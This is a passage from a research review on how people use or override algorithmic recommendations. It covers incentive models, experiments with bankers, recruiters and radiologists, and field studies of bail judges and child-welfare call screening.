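The reviewer also suffers a personal loss, Δ, if she rejects a recommendation to play safe and the risk goes badly. Her limit then falls to *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ). If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1 and Δ is 2, it falls from 50% to 25%. A doctor who still puts the risk at 40% after considering the recommendation thinks the test is unnecessary but orders it anyway. This looks like automation bias to an observer, but she does not trust the system too much, so training her to be more sceptical would do little good.

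McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the extra cost has an institutional source and a psychological one. After a bad outcome, a doctor may have to defend a departure from accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a poor hire if the software approved of the candidate. This institutional pressure is often stronger for one kind of error than the other, since an unnecessary test rarely causes an outcry but a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit. The psychological source is that people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and the recommendation may set the point from which they measure both.

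When people have more to lose personally, they follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions on average. A reviewer who is certain of the answer is unaffected, so the harm occurs in difficult cases, where her private knowledge might have been decisive. In extreme cases, people decide worse with a recommendation than without one.

This gives organisations a further reason to hold back some recommendations. When the system can also answer "don't know", the reviewer learns that the case is borderline and has no recommendation to go against. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the reviewer faces no personal penalty for deciding without a recommendation, some scheme of this kind does at least as well as either the person or the system alone. They also show that hiding middling risk scores can improve decisions, even though it removes information. If the reviewer had no fear of departing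 from the system, hiding the scores would only do harm. An organisation therefore needs to know why its staff agree with a system before it decides how much of its output to show them.

### When agreement looks like a lack of skill

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, describes the opposite pressure. In his model, a worker forecasts which of two outcomes will occur, and a manager sees the forecast, the algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. Highly skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and less skilled workers are less accurate. Workers know their own skill level but the manager does not, and they want the manager to think they are skilled.

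The firm wants skilled workers to use their own judgement and everyone else to follow the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would show that a worker was skilled, so everybody would have a reason to override it. Less skilled workers therefore sometimes go against the algorithm even when they know it is more likely to be right.

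In Weitzner's numerical example, half the workers are skilled and are right 62% of the time, the other half are right 55% of the time, and the algorithm is right 60% of the time. Ideal use of the algorithm would make forecasts 61% accurate. But less skilled workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it, and overall accuracy is 58.5%, lower than the algorithm's alone. Weitzner expects the problem to be smaller where decisions are frequent, because the manager soon learns which workers are skilled.

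Almog tested whether being watched has this effect. He hired 450 freelance workers to categorise blurred images with help from an AI model that was right 85% of the time. Each worker chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of another, better-paid job. When the specialist could see only accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the specialist could also see how often they switched, the figure fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

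The fear was reasonable, because when Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one mistake. The experiment supports Weitzner's general mechanism, but the workers seemed most worried about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement, whereas in Weitzner's model they worry about appearing unskilled.

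### Too few overrides or too many

Almog's model can represent both pressure to override the system and pressure to follow it. If the system is right with probability *κ*, workers maximise accuracy by keeping a conflicting answer only when they are more than *κ* sure of it. If an evaluator dislikes visible reliance on the system, the workers' threshold becomes *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty measured in accuracy. With *κ* at 85% and *λ* at 10 points, workers keep any answer they are more than 75% sure of. If the evaluator instead rewards reliance by the same amount, they need to be more than 95% sure, and accuracy falls in both cases.

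Fear of defying a default lowers both *h* and *f*, while the wish to look skilled raises both. The success rate of overrides can therefore suggest which motive is at work. Where both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overrides that are almost always right suggest that staff are keeping quiet about other doubts. Overrides that are mostly wrong suggest that staff are either showing off or honestly overconfident. Weitzner cites a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but he accepts that some of them may have been mistaken rather than trying to look skilled.

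Weitzner also predicts fewer needless overrides as a system becomes more accurate. Overriding it becomes riskier, and skilled workers disagree with it less often, so disagreement is a weaker sign of skill. This qualifies the result in the table, where the reviewer did not adjust at all.

The two pressures can also partly offset each other. A doctor who wants to look independent but fears a complaint may override the system about as often as she should. If her hospital removes only the fear, she may start to override it too often.

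### What an organisation could change

An organisation could stop blaming staff for overrides that were reasonable when they made them. This should raise *h*, but it may also raise *f*, because staff would risk less blame for careless overrides too. A more balanced policy would examine harmful agreements with the system as closely as harmful overrides. In the medical test example, adding a personal penalty of 2 for ordering an unnecessary test on the system's advice would return the doctor's limit to 50%. Such a policy is difficult to apply because many needless safe choices are never discovered.

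Requiring reviewers to justify every override discourages both good and bad overrides. Take 1,000 cases from the system that errs 4% of the time. If the requirement cuts the share of errors the reviewer corrects (*h*) from 60% to 40%, and the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides (*f*) from 5% to 1%, she corrects 16 errors and adds about 10, so review becomes useful. If *h* falls to 20% instead, she corrects only 8, and review still adds more errors than it removes. Requiring reasons for agreement as well would stop disagreement from being more work, but it takes time and encourages stock answers.

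Hiding the recommendation from managers would weaken both pressures, since nobody could compare it with the decision. But developers need to see a system's outputs to maintain it, and Weitzner notes that firms may be tempted to look anyway. The organisation would also lose the evidence from recorded overrides. Reassurance is a gentler option, but in Almog's experiment, telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong record did not help.

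In the model in *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), giving staff less explanation of the system's reasoning can improve the decisions of those who are protecting their reputations, because they find a less interpretable system more persuasive. Staff with no such motive decide less accurately when they are given less explanation.

Pay is harder to get right. In Weitzner's model, a long-term wage that does not depend on performance removes the reason to show off, but it may attract mainly less skilled applicants. If reviewers are paid for accuracy instead, they need more money to keep checking as the system improves, because their checks change the result less often. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

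Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment based only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero. In a simple version of their model, getting a reviewer to catch 60% of errors takes a reward of 7.5 units per correct answer when the system is wrong 8% of the time, and 15 units when it is wrong 4% of the time.

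They propose planting errors and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 10% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of 6 units produces the same 60%, however accurate the system is. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. A hospital would also have to make sure that a planted error the reviewer missed never reached a patient.

In the model, effort can only correct errors, so *f* is zero. With real yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer could collect every bonus by overriding every case. The organisation would therefore also need test cases where the system is known to be right, and a penalty for overriding them.

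## Experiments on people reviewing algorithmic recommendations

Economic models can explain why a reviewer might follow or override a system too often, but they cannot show which happens more. Experimenters can find out by giving people recommendations and counting how many good and bad ones they accept. Because the experimenters usually know the right answers, they also avoid the selective labels problem, which hides many of the mistakes reviewers make at work.

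### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review stops a biased system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

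The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. 477 of the professionals saw grades from a generic AI, 474 saw grades from a fair AI, and 460 had no AI. Recruiters earned more if an applicant they chose had completed many sums, and bankers earned more if an applicant they chose had repaid a lot. The researchers warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

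The professionals mostly disregarded the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Afterwards, the two groups rated their AI as about equally fair, although everyone had read a description of the one they were using.

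Bankers earned less because they did not follow every AI recommendation. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) calculate that bankers with the generic AI would have got back 119.8 points on a loan of 100 by following every recommendation. They got back 109.8, about the same as bankers with no AI (109.1). Bankers with the fair AI got back 107.2 and could have got back 114.9. The figures for following every recommendation may be too high, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the models. Participants without AI did no better than if they had chosen at random, so professional experience may have been little use in guessing which applicants were good at sums.

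The grades still shifted choices in a consistent direction. Participants tended to favour women when they had no AI, and this preference disappeared with the fair AI. The two publications differ slightly on the generic AI's effect. The conference paper reports that the generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, whereas the body of the full report describes a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male participants.

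The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian participants. The fair AI did not reduce German participants' bias against Italians. It gave no grade for nationality, but participants could still see where each applicant came from. An employer who removes a characteristic from a model would therefore also have to consider hiding it from reviewers.

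The researchers found no evidence for their worry that a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them an accurate baseline to adjust. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with either AI and with no AI.

In follow-up interviews, the 13 volunteers generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One German banker asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

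An experiment with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but it suggests how review can fail even when the reviewer recognises the bias. The generic AI's advice was also the more profitable, so a banker who wanted to serve the bank had a reason to follow it.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists in another experiment had the opposite problem and accepted a lot of bad advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

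When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the time, respectively. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience therefore made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong.

The radiologists also rejected good advice. Applied to the 40 test images, these rates mean that an inexperienced radiologist corrected about 2 of the 12 wrong suggestions and misread about 6 of the 28 images with right ones. Overall, 62% of their answers were correct, whereas accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. A very experienced radiologist would have reached about 71%. The same person can thus show automation bias and make needless overrides in one session, and an average rate of agreement would not reveal either problem.

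Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which is usually the more cautious error. They may have feared missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm, or they may have been less sure of their own reading.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong on 30% of images, as this one was. Only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society that published the study.

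Automation bias may be weaker among professionals in general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own work, and three more studies of such experts found only weak evidence of it. The survey attributes this difference to online workers having little incentive to check anything. That cannot fully explain automation bias, since the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task.

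### Recruiters with better and worse software

If people check less when they trust a system more, a better system could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters for an hour at their usual rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an OECD survey that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were correct.

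Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without software or with a program that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters knew how accurate their program was and received feedback on the first 12 applications. The table shows results for the remaining 32 applications, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with software are the average for those without it plus his estimated effects.

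| Program | Program alone | Recruiter's accuracy | Recruiter agreed with program | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Worse | about 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Better | about 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better program were less accurate than those with the worse one, but the evidence is weak. The gap was one percentage point, which could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.52). It is clearer on a second measure, a ten-point scale that gives more credit for confident right answers, but still borderline (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06). There is much stronger evidence that recruiters with the worse program spent longer on each application, by about 11 seconds. This supports the economists' prediction that people have less reason to check a system as it improves.

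However, "falling asleep" is a misleading description of what went wrong. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better program would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters with that program rejected about a quarter of its recommendations and were about ten percentage points less accurate than it was. Even those with the near-perfect program, who had read that it was correct in more than 99% of cases, rejected about 15% of its recommendations. They reviewed applications more quickly but still overruled the software, which is worse than either reviewing carefully or accepting every recommendation.

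The near-perfect program raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 16.8 points, but that of more experienced recruiters by only 10.9. With the worse program, the more experienced group gained more (3.1 points against 0.4). Their independence from the software helped them when it was poor but limited their gains when it was good. An organisation that switches to more accurate software may therefore need to tell its most senior reviewers, in particular, how much less often they should disagree with it.

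Dell'Acqua suggests that firms might sometimes prefer a less accurate program that keeps people attentive, but his results give employers little reason to do so. Even with a recruiter's help, both imperfect programs performed far worse than the better program did alone.

### Aversion, appreciation and the wish for control

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 experiment in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own. Most people who had not seen the algorithm at work chose it. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a person's forecasts, even when they had also seen that the person's were worse.

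In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. People may trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it err, which could reconcile this finding with evidence that people distrust algorithms. Experienced professionals in the experiments relied less on advice than other people did and were less accurate as a result, much like the senior recruiters with good software in Dell'Acqua's study.

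People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can alter its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how 20 American school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. A second group could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace any 10 of the 20. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

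Participants who could make these limited changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and they made better forecasts. In a second study, how much they could change the forecasts made little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did. Dietvorst and his colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot.

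That helps an employer with a good model, because letting staff make small adjustments wins their acceptance without making the forecasts much worse. It is a concern if the model is bad, because a manager can't take staff's satisfaction with a trivial amount of control as evidence that they could correct a serious fault. A doctor allowed to move a patient's risk score by a few points, for example, would still be working with a score that predicts cost.

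### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

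People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better, but it is the relevant one for a manager deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that already works.

The average combines opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite earlier experiments that used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination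 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

This fits the condition for useful overrides. It also means the results may be out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023 and may now outperform people on many tasks where people used to do better.

The type of work mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers of decision systems do, humans and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Experts and laypeople did not differ significantly, which is another reason to doubt that professional training is enough to make review work.

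In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and software separate parts of the task in advance. Those three had better results on average (*g* = 0.22), but they are too few for a reliable estimate, and the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

One successful alternative is to combine answers from several people and programs. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because people and programs made different kinds of error. A hospital could use this method for difficult diagnoses, but it would be harder to justify for thousands of routine decisions where the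 software is meant to save staff time.

### Time pressure, explanations and accountability

Recent experiments have varied the conditions under which people review recommendations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in pathology, the examination of tissue samples. AI advice led participants into errors they were unlikely to have made alone, as older research had found. Time pressure seemed to make these errors more serious, though not more frequent. Participants who followed wrong advice in a hurry gave answers that were further from the correct ones.

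AI advice also seemed to reduce the overall loss of accuracy under time pressure. A hospital short of time might therefore benefit on average from the software but make worse mistakes in a few cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that its simulation of time pressure may have affected the result, so a busy laboratory could also see more frequent errors.

In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI did together, although explanations have been a popular remedy for both kinds of misplaced trust. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report a similar result from their own experiment. Participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. *Confirmation bias*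 (2025), which describes two studies of people judging an AI that is usually but not always right, also concludes that it is hard to give them meaningful help.

An explanation can give reviewers a false idea of how a system works. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI displayed a separate grade for each characteristic of an applicant. Several professionals inferred that it just added up the characteristics, and said they were better at judging how age, education and income fit together. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the underlying model could account for such combinations, but that the simplified display hid this. The professionals may have been overriding the AI because they wrongly believed it could not consider how characteristics combine.

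More encouragingly, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. Such explanations may give reviewers information they cannot see in a single case file. This result qualifies the earlier finding about explanations but does not overturn it, because most earlier experiments measured whether people became more accurate, not fairer. The parole experiment also measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI, which counts agreement with good advice as well as bad.

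The effect of accountability is harder to judge. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography study, told RSNA that automation bias can decrease when people feel accountable for their own decisions. Much depends on what they feel accountable for. Almog's freelance workers became less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they relied on the AI. An employer who records every use of the system may intend to hold staff accountable for the quality of their decisions, but instead make them answer for whether they needed help.

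Two remedies that seem promising have been tested less in these experiments. The first is requiring staff to give reasons for overriding a recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that systems let staff justify their overrides, but they did not compare people who had to do so with people who did not. It is therefore unclear whether such a requirement would discourage more bad overrides than good ones.

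The second is planting errors. The mammography study did this in effect, using 12 wrong suggestions to measure how far radiologists would follow bad advice. The results revealed a weakness that ordinary accuracy figures might have hidden. A hospital that wanted to try the bonuses for planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose could start with this measurement, which would at least show how many wrong suggestions its radiologists accept.

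### What a short experiment leaves out

All of these tasks were brief. The bankers made 12 choices, the recruiters worked for about an hour, and the radiologists read 50 images. The radiologists read the mammograms faster as the experiment went on, but such a short session cannot show how reviewers would behave after a year of mostly correct suggestions. They might become careless, or they might learn which kinds of case the software gets wrong, which Dell'Acqua's recruiters had little time to do.

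The experimenters also decided in advance what counted as a good decision. Dell'Acqua told recruiters to consider only mathematical ability and to leave every other hiring goal to a separate process, so choosing a slightly weaker mathematician because she seemed likely to help her colleagues would have counted as a mistake. The Joint Research Centre's experiment defined a good employee as someone who could add quickly. These simplifications let the experimenters score people's answers, but they leave out the unmeasured values that a human reviewer is often there to protect.

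Participants had little to lose. The Joint Research Centre paid recruiters about €6 on average and bankers about €4.40, and nobody risked a complaint or a missed promotion. The experiments therefore mostly lacked both the fear of blame that can make a doctor order an unnecessary test and the employer whose interests the interviewees said they would put first. Almog's experiment is a partial exception because it offered a chance of better-paid work.

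The participants also worked alone. A radiologist in a hospital can show a puzzling scan to a colleague. Colleagues who compare cases may discover that the software keeps making the same mistake, or they may persuade each other that it is reliable. Experiments on isolated individuals cannot show which is more common.

Participants also had no way to change the system itself. The bankers with the generic AI knew that it took gender and nationality into account. They could reject its advice on any of their 12 pairs, but they could not ask anyone for a model that left out those two factors.

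## Records of staff overriding systems at work

Workplace records reflect many of the influences that short experiments leave out, such as the threat of a scandal and years of habit. But they are subject to the selective labels problem, which most experiments avoid.

### The missing outcomes

Court records show the results of judges' lenient overrides but not of their harsh ones, a problem known as selective labels. If a system recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the records show whether he later missed a court date. If the system recommends release and the judge detains him, he cannot miss a court date while he is in jail, so nobody can check whether the judge was right.

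An analyst could calculate results under the best and worst cases for every missing outcome, but the range may be too wide to be useful. In the first bail study below, this approach gave a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

Researchers have found better methods. When cases are assigned to judges at random, the lenient judges' records suggest what would have happened to people the strict judges detained if they had been released. When a software fault shows staff a wrong score, researchers can see whether the staff follow it. Researchers can also use field experiments, which randomly assign the system, or the power to override it, to some cases or staff. It also helps to use an outcome recorded for everyone, such as whether they were admitted to hospital.

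### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant can leave jail before trial, and on what conditions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; journal version 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. This is the bail study that Weitzner cites.

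The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They received a report with a score from 1 to 6 for each of those risks. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

A judge who releases very few people may see little misconduct even if she chooses them badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Let *M*ⱼ be the share of judge *j*'s released defendants who committed misconduct. Let *A*ⱼ be the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

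Δⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *A*ⱼ.

A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would get a result of zero. A positive result means she released riskier people than the algorithm would have.

Court records show *M*ⱼ but not *A*ⱼ, because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail. The researchers could estimate *A*ⱼ because the court's rota made it close to random which judge heard a case within a given shift, so the judges dealt with similar defendants on average. They took all defendants below a certain risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group were released, and repeated this for other risk scores.

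The researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, and they calculate that following the algorithm at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents a year. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. That estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the main result.

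Among defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so, so the defendants they jailed seem to have been safer on average than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, nearly 15 per 100 defendants instead of about 13, because the court released only 83% of them.

The main result does not depend much on how the researchers extrapolated. In their most cautious version, which extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst case beyond that, at least 87% of judges still do worse than the algorithm.

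### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Differences between judges persisted, so luck alone does not explain this result. Judges whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases averaged 0.69 points above it in the second half.

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm from the rest. They call the rest "high-skill", but some of these judges may also have done worse than the algorithm, so the group's habits are only a rough guide to those of the best 10% of judges.

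The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, so a manager could not have told them apart by counting overrides. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference to which group a person was in. Only police work did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, which was a better predictor. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to require money for release, although the report did not show what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often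 ordered drug and alcohol conditions or supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less on race.

Supervision and treatment might also prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' advantage may come from helping the people they released rather than from predicting more accurately who was safe to release. The comparison cannot separate these effects.

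After the weaker judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event, partly because the effect faded quickly and misconduct did not fall measurably.

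The researchers tested whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other goal. The results were similar when they counted only new arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society. They were also similar across defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, with at least 74% of judges doing worse than the algorithm in every group. About a third of the judges treated White and non-White defendants of equal risk more equally than the algorithm would have, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so a conflict between accuracy and racial fairness does not explain the poor results.

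### A recommendation that contained no new prediction

Angelova and colleagues measured how good judges' decisions were when they departed from recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measured how much a recommendation changes what judges do, using a natural experiment in Kentucky (a situation in which similar cases are treated differently without a researcher arranging it).

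Before June 2011, Kentucky's court staff calculated a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant, and could mention it when they telephoned a judge for a bail decision. That month, a new state law recommended release without a money payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. The calculation stayed the same. Judges could still require money by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

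Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which had no new recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 50%. Part of the increase may have come from another change in the law, which required staff to tell judges the risk level, but Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, Albright finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off. The effect should have been small if the recommendation influenced judges only by telling them about risk.

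A further check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the official risk level added almost no information. The rate of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since a judge who followed it could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This supports McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which people follow recommendations because departing from them is personally risky. But the recommendation was also part of a state law, and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law rather than fear of blame. Advice from a software supplier might therefore have less influence.

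The choice of cut-off was a policy decision. Judges had been lenient in 32% of cases, and the new recommendation of leniency applied to 90%. The state could have used the same risk scores to recommend leniency for far fewer people. An organisation that checks only whether its predictions have changed would miss a change like this one.

Albright suggests another explanation for the bail judges' reaction to violent cases. If such a case draws public attention to lenient judges, a mistaken release has worse consequences for them personally. Training them to ignore vivid events would then not remove their reason to be cautious.

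### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect an investigator should follow up. The county's hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Since August 2016 the workers have also had a score from 1 to 20, which summarises hundreds of items in county records. The score is the higher of two predictions for any child in the report, one of removal from home and one of another call to the hotline. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

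De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a system that for a time sometimes showed workers the wrong score because some database queries wrongly returned zeros. They recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. Creating such errors deliberately in an experiment would have been unethical.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. When a case deserved the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate it if the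 displayed score was far too low as if it was correct.

The 57% figure is less impressive by itself, because workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels but also roughly a third of all labels. By the earlier count of errors corrected and added, such overrides would reduce errors only if about 40% of the labels were mistaken. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the errors as often mild, so the true share was probably lower. However, this calculation treats every correct label as proof that a family needed an investigation, and the county never expected workers to follow the score in every case. Another reason for caution is that some recalculated scores differed because staff had updated a family's records since the call, not because of the fault.

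De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped the workers. First, they could hear the allegation and look up the original records, so a zero in the score calculation did not hide a family's history from them. Second, they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to do without it. The records do not show what a worker noticed in any particular case, but other researchers have since interviewed workers about this.

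The workers corrected many individual cases but did not find the fault. The screen showed only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the problem if they had seen the inputs, although they might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in another US county. They randomised access to the score across 4,681 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and they could consult the score or ignore it. When the score was available, the teams used it in at least 73% of decisions.

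The researchers linked the reports to statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. This avoids much of the selective labels problem. Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower than in the control group. The number of investigations did not rise, either overall or among children with high scores. The teams seem to have changed which families they investigated, without simply choosing those with the highest scores.

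According to meeting notes, teams discussed family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances more when they had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave workers a quick summary of the family's past, which left them more time to consider the new allegation. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

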